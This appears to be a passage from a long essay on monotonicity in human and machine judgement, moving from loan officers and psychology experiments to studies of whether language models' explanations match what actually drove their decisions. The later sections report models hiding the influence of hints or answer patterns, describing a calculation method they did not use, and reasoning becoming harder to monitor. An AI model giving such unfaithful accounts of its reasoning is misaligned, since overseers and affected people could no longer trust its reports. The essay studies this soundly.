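Blood pressure is a simpler case. Very low pressure can mean that a patient is in shock, and very high pressure can cause a stroke, so a risk score that only rises with pressure would be wrong at the low end. An engineer could restore monotonicity by replacing the pressure with its distance from the healthy range, but would have to know that range.

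A violation is therefore not necessarily a mistake. A rough test is whether people would stand by their judgments after seeing both cases together. The officer would, because she could explain why the claim of 400,000 worried her.

### People expect a rising line

In experiments on function learning, people see one quantity, predict another and then see the right answer. Their first guesses usually follow a rising straight line, and they learn such lines faster than any other relation.

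Psychologists have also passed a relation down a chain of learners. Each student saw horizontal bars of various lengths and used a slider to predict the height of a vertical bar. After 50 trials with feedback, she made further predictions without it, and the next student learned from those predictions as if they were correct. The 288 students formed 32 chains of nine. A quarter of the chains started with a rising line, a quarter with a falling line, a quarter with a U-shaped curve and a quarter with random pairs. In the end, 28 chains settled on a rising line, three on a falling line and one didn't settle.

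A simplified calculation shows why the chains reveal what learners expected beforehand. Suppose every learner starts out 90% sure that the line rises and 10% sure that it falls, and that the data she sees point the right way 80% of the time. By Bayes's rule, her confidence in a rising line becomes

- if the data point up: (0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.97
- if the data point down: (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69

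Suppose she then settles on a rising line with that probability. If the first learner in a chain believed in a falling line, the second settles on a rising one with a probability of 0.2 × 0.97 + 0.8 × 0.69, or about 75%. The probability is 87% for the third learner and about 90% for the fourth and all later ones. That 90% is the learners' original expectation, and the first learner's belief no longer affects the result.

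The bars had no meaning for the students, so the experiment shows what people assume when they know nothing about a subject. People can learn otherwise, since in all eight chains that started with a falling line, at least one student passed it on. But an officer who has met few rich applicants may assume that the line keeps rising. Such assumptions can do harm. In a later experiment, 1,250 people tried to improve virtual technologies inherited from earlier participants, and they ended up with worse ones when the task didn't suit their biases.

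### Less ice cream for more money

The best-known evidence that people's judgements are not always monotonic comes from *Less Is Better* (Hsee, 1998). Hsee asked 83 students to imagine a goodbye gift from a friend. Some imagined a $55 coat from a shop where coats cost $50 to $500, and others a $45 scarf from a shop where scarves cost $5 to $50. The students given the scarf scenario rated their friend as more generous (5.63 against 5.00 on a scale from 0 to 6).

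In another study, 69 students said how much they would pay for ice cream on a beach. One vendor put 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup, and the other put 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup, so it rose above the rim. In a third study, 104 students priced sets of dinnerware. The smaller set had 24 intact pieces. The larger set had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups and eight saucers. Two of the cups and seven of the saucers were broken, which left 31 intact pieces.

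| | Option with more | Option with less |
|---|---|---|
| Ice cream, priced alone | $1.66 | $2.26 |
| Ice cream, priced side by side | $1.85 | $1.56 |
| Dinnerware, priced alone | $23.25 | $32.69 |
| Dinnerware, priced side by side | $32.03 | $29.70 |

Hsee argues that people who see only one option rely on whatever is easy to evaluate. Few people know whether 8 ounces of ice cream is a lot, but anyone can see that a cup isn't full. When people see both servings, they can compare the amounts directly, and the cups matter less. He expected people in the ice cream business, who know what 8 ounces is worth, to be less likely to make the mistake even when they see only one serving.

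A loan officer who reads one file at a time could make a similar mistake. A nurse on 45,000 may seem well paid and a lawyer on 55,000 badly paid, although the lawyer has more money to repay a loan.

However, each of these comparisons changes more than one input. The larger serving of ice cream also came in a larger cup, and the students would presumably have paid more for 8 ounces than for 7 in the same cup. Even the dinnerware prices fit a rule that is monotonic in every input. Someone who adds $1.36 for each intact piece and subtracts $2.11 for each broken one would pay 24 × 1.36, or about $32.69, for the small set and 31 × 1.36 − 9 × 2.11, or about $23.25, for the large one. This rule is mistaken because it subtracts money for broken pieces, which a buyer can throw away.

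Hsee wrote that people who value the lesser option more are not, strictly speaking, breaking the rule of preferring an option that is better in every way, because only the experimenter knows about both options. He found that irrelevant things, such as the size of a cup, can outweigh relevant ones.

The effect is well established. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), a project that retested 28 findings in many countries, gave the gift scenario to 7,646 people, with prices adjusted for inflation. The scarf again scored higher (5.50 against 4.61). The difference was 0.78 standard deviations, compared with 0.69 in Hsee's study. *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations* (Vonasch, Hung and colleagues, 2023) repeated the three studies with 403 people. The effect was larger than Hsee's for the gifts (0.99 standard deviations against 0.70), smaller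 for the ice cream (0.32 against 0.74) and somewhat smaller for the dinnerware (0.76 against 0.97).

The reversal when people see both options is less certain. Vonasch and colleagues found a modest preference for the larger serving of ice cream and almost none for the larger set of dinnerware (an effect of 0.09, with a margin of error that included zero). Seeing both sets removed the mistake but did not clearly lead people to pay more for the better one. A talk at the SIPS 2025 conference, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition*, argued that this casts doubt on the mechanism Hsee proposed. Perhaps some people who saw both sets still felt that broken saucers spoil a set. That would fit the rule that subtracts $2.11 for each broken saucer, and it is a different mistake from not knowing how many pieces is a lot.

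### Facts that weaken other facts

In 1981, Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Richard Lemley described a related effect, which they called the dilution effect. Their participants used a fact that seemed informative, such as the subject a student studied, to predict something else about the person, such as how much electric shock he would tolerate. When the researchers added irrelevant facts, the predictions became less extreme.

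An earlier experiment by James Shanteau shows the size of the effect in a task with a known right answer. An experimenter drew beads from one of two boxes and put each bead back before drawing again. Box A was 70% white and 30% red, and box B was the reverse. Each white bead multiplies the odds in favour of box A by 7/3, and each red bead divides them by 7/3, so a white and a red bead cancel out.

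| Beads drawn so far | Correct probability of box A | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 white | 84% | 69.3% |
| 3 white, 1 red | 84% | 64.0% |
| 4 white, 2 red | 84% | 60.6% |

People were too cautious to begin with, and each uninformative pair of beads made them more cautious.

An extra favourable fact could lower a person's overall judgement if they average evidence when they should add it. Suppose an officer rates each fact about an applicant from 0 to 10, where 5 is neutral, and averages the ratings. A spotless payment record gets 9. If the applicant also mentions a small savings account, which gets 6, the average falls to 7.5, even though the savings count in her favour. If the officer instead added up how far each rating is above neutral, the total would rise from 4 to 5.

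Averaging meets the formal definition of monotonicity as long as the number of facts stays the same. If the savings account were bigger and scored 7, the average would rise to 8. The officer violates monotonicity only if mentioning some savings counts as more of something than mentioning none. An applicant would see it that way, and would expect adding a weak reference to a strong file to help, or at least do no harm.

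Psychologists disagree about whether dilution is a mistake. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes part of it to people's expectation that what they are told is relevant, so someone told about an applicant's hobbies reasonably assumes they matter. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, attribute it to what the extra facts suggest about the person. An engineering student who writes poetry seems less like a typical engineer, so people rely less on their beliefs about engineers. Facts that make the student seem more typical can have the opposite effect.

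*Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* challenges the idea that people combine evidence badly. It used simple visual tasks in which the strength of the evidence was known. It traced the gap mainly to people overestimating one piece of evidence when the other was missing, apparently because they assumed the missing piece would agree with it. This can't explain the bead experiment, in which people underestimated the evidence from the start, but it may well apply to an officer who sees a good payment record and assumes the rest of the file is just as good.

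Asking for explanations may make dilution worse. In *Accountability*, Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger found that irrelevant facts influenced people more when they expected to have to justify their predictions, probably because they were trying to take everything into account. If a bank makes its officers defend every decision, they could therefore give more weight to irrelevant facts such as applicants' hobbies.

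### Reasons that a further fact can overturn

Logicians use "monotonic" in a different sense. They call an inference monotonic if adding premises never overturns its conclusion. In symbols, if Γ ⊢ A then Γ, B ⊢ A, where Γ is a set of premises, A is a conclusion and B is any further premise. Mathematical proofs have this property, but most everyday reasons don't, and philosophers call those reasons defeasible. For example, a loan officer concludes that an applicant will repay because she has a steady job and a clean record, but withdraws that conclusion on learning that the applicant's employer is about to close.

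Ruth Byrne showed in 1989 how readily people do this. She told participants that a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to write, and that she does have one. Nearly all (96%) concluded that she would study late. When Byrne added that the woman will study late if the library stays open, only 38% did. The conclusion still follows in classical logic, but the participants may have stopped believing that an essay is always enough to send her to the library. In that case, they were doubting a premise rather than making a logical error.

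The two senses of monotonicity are independent. Under the rule with an exception for illness, an officer may infer from two missed payments that the bank will refuse someone, then change her mind when she finds a doctor's letter. Her inference is defeasible, but the score is still monotonic in the formal sense, because a letter never lowers it and another missed payment never raises it.

In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), Jonathan Dancy argued at length that a consideration that counts in favour of something in one case can count for nothing in another, or even against it. This conflicts with monotonicity in both senses. In one of his examples, the fact that something looks red is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But if I know I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same fact is a reason to believe that it is blue, not an outweighed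 reason to believe that it is red.

Critics reply that the example leaves out part of the reason. If the full reason is that the thing looks red *and my eyesight is normal*, it always counts the same way. Dancy would say that normal eyesight is a condition that allows the look to be a reason, not part of the reason. This distinction matters less for judging an explanation than whether the speaker can say when her reason applies. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge have argued that reasons could behave as Dancy describes and still follow general principles, since a principle can specify when a reason reverses. The stockbroker who liked high dividends when profit margins were falling and disliked them when margins were rising had a principle of this kind. So a judgement can be non-monotonic without being arbitrary, but a short explanation of it is riskier. For example, "You got the loan because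 of your high income" could mislead an applicant who then claims to earn 400,000.

Courts need some monotonicity to follow precedent. John Horty (2011) formalised this in "Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent". Suppose each factor in a case favours either the plaintiff or the defendant, and a court has decided for the plaintiff. If a later case has all the factors that favoured the plaintiff and no new ones favouring the defendant, the plaintiff's case is at least as strong as before, so the court must decide it the same way.

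A bank could adopt the same principle. If it approved a man with a steady job despite one missed payment, it would have to approve a woman with a steady job, one missed payment and some savings. But if she had also been bankrupt, her case would no longer be at least as strong as his, and the bank could refuse her.

In Horty's preferred version, which constrains later courts more, the court also states which of the factors favouring the plaintiff its decision rests on. If the bank says it approved the man because of his steady job, it commits itself to the view that a steady job outweighs one missed payment. It must then approve other people with steady jobs whose only drawback is one missed payment, even if they lack some advantage that he had. The bank may still reject someone who has a new drawback, such as bankruptcy. So further facts can override the stated reason, as they can everyday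 reasons, while the decisions remain monotonic.

All of this requires agreement on which side each factor favours. If Dancy is right that a factor can favour one side in one case and the other side in another, a case with more supposedly favourable factors isn't necessarily stronger. Courts and banks can tolerate this if such changes are rare and someone records the exceptions. Precedent also differs from a natural tendency, because an institution imposes it on people who might otherwise be inconsistent. The woman with savings can appeal to precedent only if she knows about the man's loan.

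### Building a direction into a model

For a linear model, an engineer imposes monotonicity by forbidding weights with the wrong sign. If the data would give income a negative weight, the computer sets it to zero. For models with curves, a standard method merges neighbouring groups that are out of order. Suppose the bank has lent to 100 people in each of four income bands, from lowest to highest, and that 70, 82, 78 and 90 of them repaid. The third band did worse than the second, so the method gives both their average:

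70%, 82%, 78%, 90% → 70%, 80%, 80%, 90%

In models made of many decision trees, the training algorithm rejects any split that would give the higher-income side a lower score, and stops later splits from undoing this. A sum of monotonic trees is also monotonic, so raising only an applicant's income can never lower their score, even if the applicant is unlike anyone in the data.

One reason to merge the bands is that small samples are noisy. With 100 people in each band, a difference between 82 and 78 could easily arise by chance, and the merged figure is probably closer to the truth. But merging would also hide a real dip. If the bands recorded what people claimed to earn, and the lower repayment rate came from people who overstated their income, the constraint would remove a pattern the officer had correctly noticed.

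The other reason is that experts prefer such models. Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (2001), in *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts*, used a computer to learn rules from two datasets, one on dementia screening and one on the risk of intellectual disability, each with and without monotonicity constraints. Without the constraints, a program can pick up a chance pattern in the data and treat forgetting today's date as a sign of a healthy memory. The constrained rules were at least as accurate as the others, and experts were on average more willing to use them.

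This is good evidence that constraints needn't reduce accuracy. The experts' willingness is harder to interpret, because they may simply have found the constrained rules more familiar, and familiarity wouldn't help them notice when a rule was wrong.

### The asthma patients

A pneumonia model that treated asthma as lowering the risk of death is the usual example of how knowing a factor's expected direction can reveal a problem. In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was among the most accurate. But a system that learned readable rules from the same data had produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk, and the researchers decided against using the network because it might have learned the same thing, or something worse that nobody had noticed. In 2015,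 Rich Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with a few interactions to the same data. They could see the asthma effect directly and could remove or correct it by hand.

Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because, as Lipton explains, they received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed treatment, these patients would get less, and the prediction would no longer hold.

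The model did not violate monotonicity in any interesting sense, because asthma was a yes-or-no input, and in a sum such an input always changes the total in the same direction. Doctors didn't expect the direction it took, so they looked for a problem, but they needed their knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma to work out what the problem was.

A monotonicity constraint would not have solved it either. Suppose 10% of ordinary pneumonia patients die, and that asthma would raise this to 30% without special care but only 8% die with it. If the model were not allowed to treat asthma as lowering risk, it would probably give asthma a weight of zero. It would then put these patients' risk at 10%, still far below the 30% they would face at home. The constraint would also remove from the model the odd link between asthma and lower risk that had alerted the doctors.

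Checking the direction of each factor's effect also misses less extreme versions of the same problem. If special care reduced the risk from another illness from 30% to 15%, the model would correctly treat that illness as raising the risk but underestimate the danger by half. Every factor would still have the expected direction, so nobody would have a reason to look for the error.

People who learn from experience can make this mistake too. A loan officer sees repayments only from people she lent to. If she lends to applicants with a missed payment only when the rest of their file is excellent, those borrowers may repay better than average, and she could conclude that missed payments are harmless. She can avoid this mistake if she remembers why she chose those borrowers, just as the doctors knew why asthma patients survived, but a model trained only on the figures lacks that information.

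### Do people lack monotonicity or only a guarantee of it?

The officer who rated eight invented applicants for a policy-capturing study gave monotonic ratings. The applicants varied on three yes-or-no cues, so 12 pairs differed in only one cue, and in those pairs the applicant with the better cue never got the lower rating. Weighted sums with fixed signs also fit most expert judgements well, which they could not do if people often counted the same factor in favour in one case and against in another.

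Real officers would do a little worse, because they don't always rate the same file the same way. Suppose a slightly higher income should add half a point to a rating, and an officer's ratings of the same file vary from day to day with a standard deviation of one point. If she rates two files that differ only in this income on different days, she will put them in the wrong order about 36% of the time. Her average ratings would be monotonic, but each applicant gets only one rating.

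Testing the officer can't rule out larger violations either, because ten yes-or-no cues give 5,120 pairs to check, and she would tire long before finishing. A computer can check a model on all of them in moments, and a model with built-in constraints doesn't need checking. A large network without constraints is no more guaranteed to be free of violations than the officer is, though an auditor can at least search it for them.

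Lipton's claim is therefore right if it means that people's decisions are not guaranteed to be monotonic, but too strong if it means that they usually aren't. People expect more of a good thing to be better, and mostly judge accordingly. They make mistakes when they see one case at a time or let irrelevant facts dilute relevant ones, but sometimes they depart from monotonicity because they know something that a fixed rule leaves out. A bank could reduce the mistakes and still allow sensible exceptions by having officers compare each new file with a few they have already decided, and give a reason whenever the stronger applicant does worse.

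## How do language models' accounts of themselves compare with people's?

A bank could give its files to a language model instead of an officer and have the model write a reason for every refusal. When Lipton wrote about explanation in 2016 and 2017, people had to build a second system to get a model's reasons in words. Today's language models use the same network to decide and to explain, and their explanations often read as well as an officer's. Researchers can therefore test a model as psychologists tested shoppers, by checking whether the reasons it gives match what influenced its choice.

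### Models with preferences nobody could guess

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ran the closest machine counterpart to the rented-home studies, and Adam Morris worked on both. They invented preferences for 100 characters, such as Macbeth, who always chose between condominiums. Each character had five random weights between −100 and +100, one for each attribute of the options. The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character. The training examples included the characters' choices but not their weights.

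Suppose Macbeth gives floor area a weight of −40 and ceiling height a weight of +90, with each attribute on a scale from 0 to 1. A large condominium with low ceilings (0.9 for floor area and 0.3 for ceiling height) scores −36 + 27 = −9. A small one with higher ceilings (0.2 and 0.6) scores −8 + 54 = 46, so he chooses the small one. A model can't rely on common sense to choose as Macbeth would, because most people want more space.

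The fine-tuned models made 50 new choices for each character, and the researchers fitted weights to them, as they would for a person. The fitted weights correlated 0.84 (GPT-4o) and 0.87 (GPT-4o-mini) with the intended ones, so both models had largely learned the preferences. The researchers then asked each model to imagine making a choice and to report only how heavily it weighed each attribute. These are the correlations between the reported weights and the fitted ones:

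| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, without the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the models could not have guessed the weights from general knowledge. For the last row, the researchers showed the models the correct weights for half the characters, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves. This training also improved the models' reports of preferences that nobody had instilled. When the models chose for 100 new characters based on their own assumptions about what those characters would like, the accuracy of their reports rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

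Plunkett and colleagues point out that the trained models come close to the best result for people, about 0.80, but the two figures measure different things. The human figure is an average of correlations within each person's own set of weights, while the models' figure covers 500 weights from 100 characters. The models' weights could also be positive or negative at random, so much of the score depends on getting the direction right. If weights are spread evenly between −100 and +100, a model that reported +100 for everything it favoured and −100 for everything it disfavoured would score about 0.87 without distinguishing large weights from small ones. If it got the direction right only four times in five, it would score about 0.52. People choosing a home usually know whether they like a good kitchen, so they had more difficulty with the sizes of the weights.

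In another respect the models had the harder test. People reported their weights after making 100 choices, which they could remember. The models chose and reported in separate sessions, so they couldn't look back at their choices. Even so, Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models were introspecting. Learning the preferences may also have taught the models to describe them, just as a woman who has long known that she hates small homes can say so without examining her latest choice.

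A model that chooses well may still report its preferences poorly. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with Qwen3, a family of models whose parameters anyone can download. Every size of model learned to choose well, with correlations of about 0.9, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, showed signs of learning to report its new preferences. Two smaller models' reports ended up with negative correlations, which the researchers can't explain. Even in a large model, accurate reporting developed later than good choices. Early in training, the model's choices matched the intended weights well (0.82), but its reports were poor (0.25). Later, its choices had improved a little (0.92) and its reports a great deal (0.83), although nobody had trained it to report anything.

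Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, examined whether the attribute a model said had mattered most in a choice between two profiles was the one that best explained the choice, judging by the model's earlier decisions. The two matched only partly. A separate scoring method also recovered the most important attribute only partly, so some of the mismatch may come from the difficulty of identifying it.

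### Reasons that leave out the cause

In these experiments the researchers asked about every attribute by name. A refused applicant usually just asks why, and the answer may leave out whatever made the difference. Miles Turpin and colleagues found this kind of omission in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude some worked multiple-choice questions, with the options reordered so that the right answer was always (A), followed by a new question. The models became more likely to answer (A) and wrote out reasoning that supported it, but almost never mentioned the pattern. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points.

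The result looks much like the stocking study's, but Smith and Miller's objection to that study does not apply here, because researchers can ask the model the same question again with the worked examples in their normal order and see whether that particular answer changes.

Those models are now old. In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers asked questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint had evidently changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor.

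Plunkett and colleagues note that studies of this kind measure which influences models mention without being asked about them, not what models can report when asked about a specific influence. This distinction matters for people too, because the students in the detergent study accepted the influence of the word pairs far more often than they volunteered it. But an applicant doesn't know which influences to ask about, so the reasons she gets without asking matter more to her.

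A model can also describe a process that it didn't use. In March 2025, Anthropic published a study of the calculations inside one of its Claude models. According to TechSpot, when the model added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another dealt with the final digits, 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1.

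According to ByteByteGo's newsletter *How Anthropic’s Claude Thinks*, this happens because the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition from text in which people describe the school method, but it developed its own way of adding during training, without anyone teaching it. If so, the model resembles the people in Nisbett and Wilson's studies, who gave explanations they had learned from their culture. The school method does prove that the answer is 95, so the model's account justifies the answer well, although it misdescribes how the model reached it. The question was also ambiguous, since "How did you do that?" can be a request for a method that the questioner could use.

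Some researchers try to train models to name what influenced them. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) inserts a piece of text into a question and rewards the model if its explanation mentions the insertion when, and only when, the insertion changed the decision. The related measure is the correlation between whether an insertion changes the decision and whether the explanation mentions it. Suppose a bank adds a sentence about voluntary work to 100 applications, which changes the model's decision on 20 of them. If the explanation mentions voluntary work in 15 of those 20 cases and in 15 of the other 80, the correlation is 0.49. A model gets no credit for mentioning every factor every time. Its explanations would never omit a real cause, but applicants couldn't tell from them which factors mattered.

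However, this standard counts a factor only if the decision would have been different without it. A steady job may strengthen an application that the bank would have approved anyway. An officer who mentioned the job would be telling the truth, but under this standard a faithful explanation should leave it out.

Asking for an explanation can also change a decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, cites studies in which asking models for explanations made them less accurate. Similarly, people who expected to have to justify their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant facts. The position paper also argues that existing tests of faithfulness rest on assumptions that don't hold when a model explains itself.

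### Can a model report more than an observer could infer?

Nisbett and Wilson thought that a person's report showed awareness only if it was more accurate than an observer's guess. Researchers who study language models use a similar test for what they call privileged access. For example, you know whether you are hungry without watching yourself eat, whereas other people have to infer it from your behaviour.

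Felix Binder and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second model did. This suggests that the first model used information that its behaviour alone doesn't reveal, but not necessarily information about its reasons. It could have worked out its answer to the hypothetical question and then reported some feature of that answer. Similarly, a person may correctly predict what she would order in a restaurant by imagining reading the menu, without learning why she would choose it.

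Other tests found no advantage. Siyuan Song and colleagues (2025) asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared their answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched another model's, and describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed.

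In another case, Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan (2025) found that a model could write a sentence and then correctly identify its own temperature, a number engineers can adjust to change how random the model's word choices are. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) reports a later finding that the model's answers followed the style of the sentence and not the setting itself, and that a different model could infer the temperature equally well from the same text. The first model had therefore been inferring its temperature from what it wrote.

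The best recent evidence on the other side comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which tested how much a model's explanations of its decisions help someone predict what it will do in other cases. The model's own explanations helped more than those by models from other families, which saw only its inputs and outputs, even when the outside models were stronger. Some of the models explaining themselves could draw on their written reasoning, which the outside models didn't see, but the advantage also appeared in a family of models that produce no such reasoning.

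That is the result one would want from a bank's model, because a refused applicant may then learn something from its explanation about how it would treat her next application. But an explanation can predict further decisions by describing their pattern, without describing how the model reached them.

### Does the report depend on what it describes?

A self-report can be accurate for the wrong reason. Suppose training teaches a model to be strict about missed payments and, separately, to write "I am strict about missed payments" when asked. The statement is true, but if engineers later made the model lenient, it might still write the same thing. Morris and Plunkett raised this worry in 2025, and *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) repeats it. The worry applies equally to a loan officer whose trainer taught her both to be strict and to call herself strict.

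*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) gives four conditions for a model's report on its internal state to count as introspection. The report must be accurate. It must also be grounded, which means that changing the state would change the report. The state must influence the report inside the model, so inferring an odd internal state from odd text that the model has already written doesn't count. Finally, the report must come from a representation *of* the internal state, and not just translate that state into words.

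Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested grounding directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He recorded the internal activity that goes with a concept, such as writing in capital letters, added it to a Claude model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. The most successful model named the concept in about 20% of trials, and models rarely claimed to notice one when he had injected nothing.

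Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that this shows a model monitoring itself. Every injection in Lindsey's experiment also made the trial unusual, so a model that merely reacted to anything unusual would give the same answers. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some topic, but left its internal activity alone. They couldn't test the Claude models, whose internals aren't available outside Anthropic. Two openly available models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, reproduced Lindsey's pattern but often mistook the prompts about obsession for injections. When the researchers offered "textual manipulation" as a third answer, the models still couldn't reliably tell the two apart.

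Singh and colleagues also re-examined studies in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own internal activity. They found that a simple classifier could predict the labels equally well from the words of the input. When they made the labels arbitrary, so that the input no longer predicted them, a model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the more common label. They conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, but they don't rule it out.

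Their strictest requirement, which is hard to meet, is evidence of a process that represents the model's own states. They imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number inside it passes a threshold. Its report would be accurate and grounded, but few people would call this introspection. An applicant needs less. If changing the weight on missed payments reliably changed what the model wrote about them, its explanation would serve her well, even if philosophers didn't call it introspection.

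In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) investigated which of its internal states a model can put into words. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated the pattern of activity that, on average over many texts, makes the model more likely to use that word now or later. Only a few dozen of these patterns are strongly active at any moment, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

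In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the pattern for "soccer" was active. When they replaced it with the pattern for "rugby", the model answered "rugby". This result was partly guaranteed, because they had chosen the patterns for their influence on words. So they split the model's representation of each concept into the part that these patterns capture, about 6 or 7% of its variance, and the rest. Swapping the small part moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest at the same strength.

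Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a test that resembles the human experiments even more closely. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The passage's language determined the language of the model's writing through a route that its report did not use. Something similar may happen when it adds 36 and 59.

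These experiments are strong evidence that a model's reports depend on a small part of its internal activity, and that much of what guides its behaviour lies outside that part. They provide less evidence about whether the model can give its reasons, because naming the sport you are thinking of is much easier than saying why you thought of it. In the experiments with injected thoughts, Gurnee and colleagues wrote the beginning of the model's answer, which stated that it had detected a thought. The model then usually named the right concept, but this doesn't show that it would have noticed the injection by itself. Their method finds only concepts that a single unit of the model's vocabulary can express, and they regard it as an approximation.

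Atkinson and colleagues applied the idea of grounding to reasons. They built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair chose well for the same character, but only one reported its weights accurately. They then scored how much each small part of the character-specific training contributed to the model's choices and how much it contributed to its reports. They compared the two lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists have the same proportions and 0 if they have nothing in common. For example, if three parts contribute 3, 1 and 0 to the choices and 2, 1 and 0 to the reports, the similarity is 0.99. If they instead contribute 0, 1 and 3 to the reports, it is 0.1.

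The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the others. A language model processes text in successive layers, and these models had 64. The 38th layer was the most important for reporting in both groups. For choosing, the most important layer was the 38th in the accurate models and the 49th in the inaccurate ones. The researchers suspect that the inaccurate models use the preference too late for the report to draw on it. An experiment with a smaller, 40-layer model supports this. Its reports became markedly more accurate when training could change only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers than when training could also change later layers.

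The two groups' scores overlap, so the test can't certify an individual model. Nobody has tried it on anything as complicated as a real loan decision. Some accurate models had a low similarity. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model might be a "correct confabulator", which reports its weights correctly through a process unconnected with its choices. Nisbett and Wilson thought many accurate human reports were like this, but they couldn't look inside a person to check.

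### Where the comparison with people breaks down

People and models both make mistakes that sound reasonable, but models learned to explain from human writing. A model was trained on many explanations of loan refusals, so it can produce a plausible one whether or not it has anything to do with the decision. A human loan officer also borrows explanations from her culture, but those are at least about people. When a model reproduces them, it may describe a process that only people go through, such as carrying the 1 when adding. Fluency is therefore even weaker evidence of faithfulness in a model's explanation than in a person's.

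A fair test is also harder to design for language models. Psychologists could compare choosers with observers who hadn't seen the options, but any other language model has read much the same text as the one being tested and can make the same guesses. Random preference weights, such as for what Macbeth wants in a condominium, are a good solution because the other model can't infer them from what it has read.

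On the other hand, researchers can check a model's report against its internals and, as in the hint studies, rerun the model to find out what changed a particular answer. People differ widely in how well they describe their method of choosing, so a bank that tested one officer would learn little about the next, but a test of one copy of a model is informative about every copy because they all have the same parameters. The result may not hold for the next version of the model. Models from the two stages of training that Atkinson and colleagues compared chose similarly well, but the accuracy of their reports changed from 0.25 to 0.83, which a bank that looked only at decisions might not have noticed. Developers replace their models every few months, so somebody would have to keep repeating the test.

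A statement also does not commit a model in the way it can commit an officer. A model normally starts each conversation without a record of the others, so its explanation affects later decisions only if someone puts it into the instructions or trains the model on it.

### Should a machine's reasons match a person's?

A quick way to judge machine explanations is by how closely they resemble human ones, and researchers have collected many human explanations for this purpose. For e-SNLI (2018), Oana-Maria Camburu and colleagues took about 570,000 pairs of sentences from an existing collection. In each pair, the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. People highlighted the words that showed why the given answer was right and explained it in their own words. ERASER (2020), by Jay DeYoung and colleagues, combines seven such collections, including e-SNLI and a set of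 film reviews, so that researchers can compare explanations in a consistent way.

For highlighted words, agreement is easy to calculate. Suppose a bank's file contains the note "Steady income, but she missed two payments last spring", and a model predicts a refusal. A person highlights *she missed two payments* as the reason, and the machine's explanation highlights *missed two payments* and *spring*. They share three words. The machine's precision is 3/4, because three of its four words are also the person's, and its recall is 3/4, because it found three of the person's four words. The usual score, F1, combines the two:

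F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.75

Another score divides the number of words that both highlighted by the number that at least one highlighted, which gives 3/5 = 0.6. ERASER counts a highlighted passage as a match if this score is above 0.5.

Written explanations are harder to score because two good ones may have few words in common. Camburu and colleagues tried a standard machine-translation measure of word overlap but did not find it reliable, so they also judged a sample of 100 explanations by hand.

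Neither score tells us what the model did. Suppose that many of the bank's past refusals happened to mention spring, and that the model learned to look for the word. It gives this note a 90% probability of refusal. To find out which words matter, ERASER also includes measures that involve deleting words and running the model again:

| Highlighted words | Agreement with the person (F1) | Fall in probability if these words are deleted | Fall in probability if only these words remain |
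|---|---|---|---|
| she missed two payments | 1 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| spring | 0 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

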